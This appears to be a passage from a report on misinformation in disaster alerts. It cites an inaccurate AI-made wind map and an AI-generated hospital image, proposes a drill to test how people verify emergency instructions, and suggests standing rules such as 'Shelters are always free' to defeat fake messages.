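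Official sources make mistakes too. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, writes that after Hurricane Isaias in October 2026, a meteorologist reported that an emergency manager in Alabama had published an inaccurate wind threat map made with an AI chatbot. Checking the map's source would have confirmed that it was official, but not that it was correct. News organisations are not fully reliable either. The Miami Herald reports that the New Zealand Herald used an AI image of a damaged Jamaican hospital and later removed it.

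The case for naming a channel rests mainly on this reasoning, since none of the accounts of Melissa or Kumamoto reports how many people checked a message or what they did afterwards. An emergency agency could find out in a drill by sending volunteers a mix of real and forged instructions, giving a random half of the volunteers the address of one official channel, and recording how many obeyed each instruction and how long they took. The delay matters because a ten-minute check is harmless four days before a hurricane but could be fatal when a tsunami is approaching.

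Standing rules would let people reject a few kinds of false message without checking them. Jamaica, for example, could print the rule "Shelters are always free" on every hurricane leaflet. This would protect people from any message demanding a shelter fee, including a deepfake of the prime minister, without making them doubt an order to evacuate.
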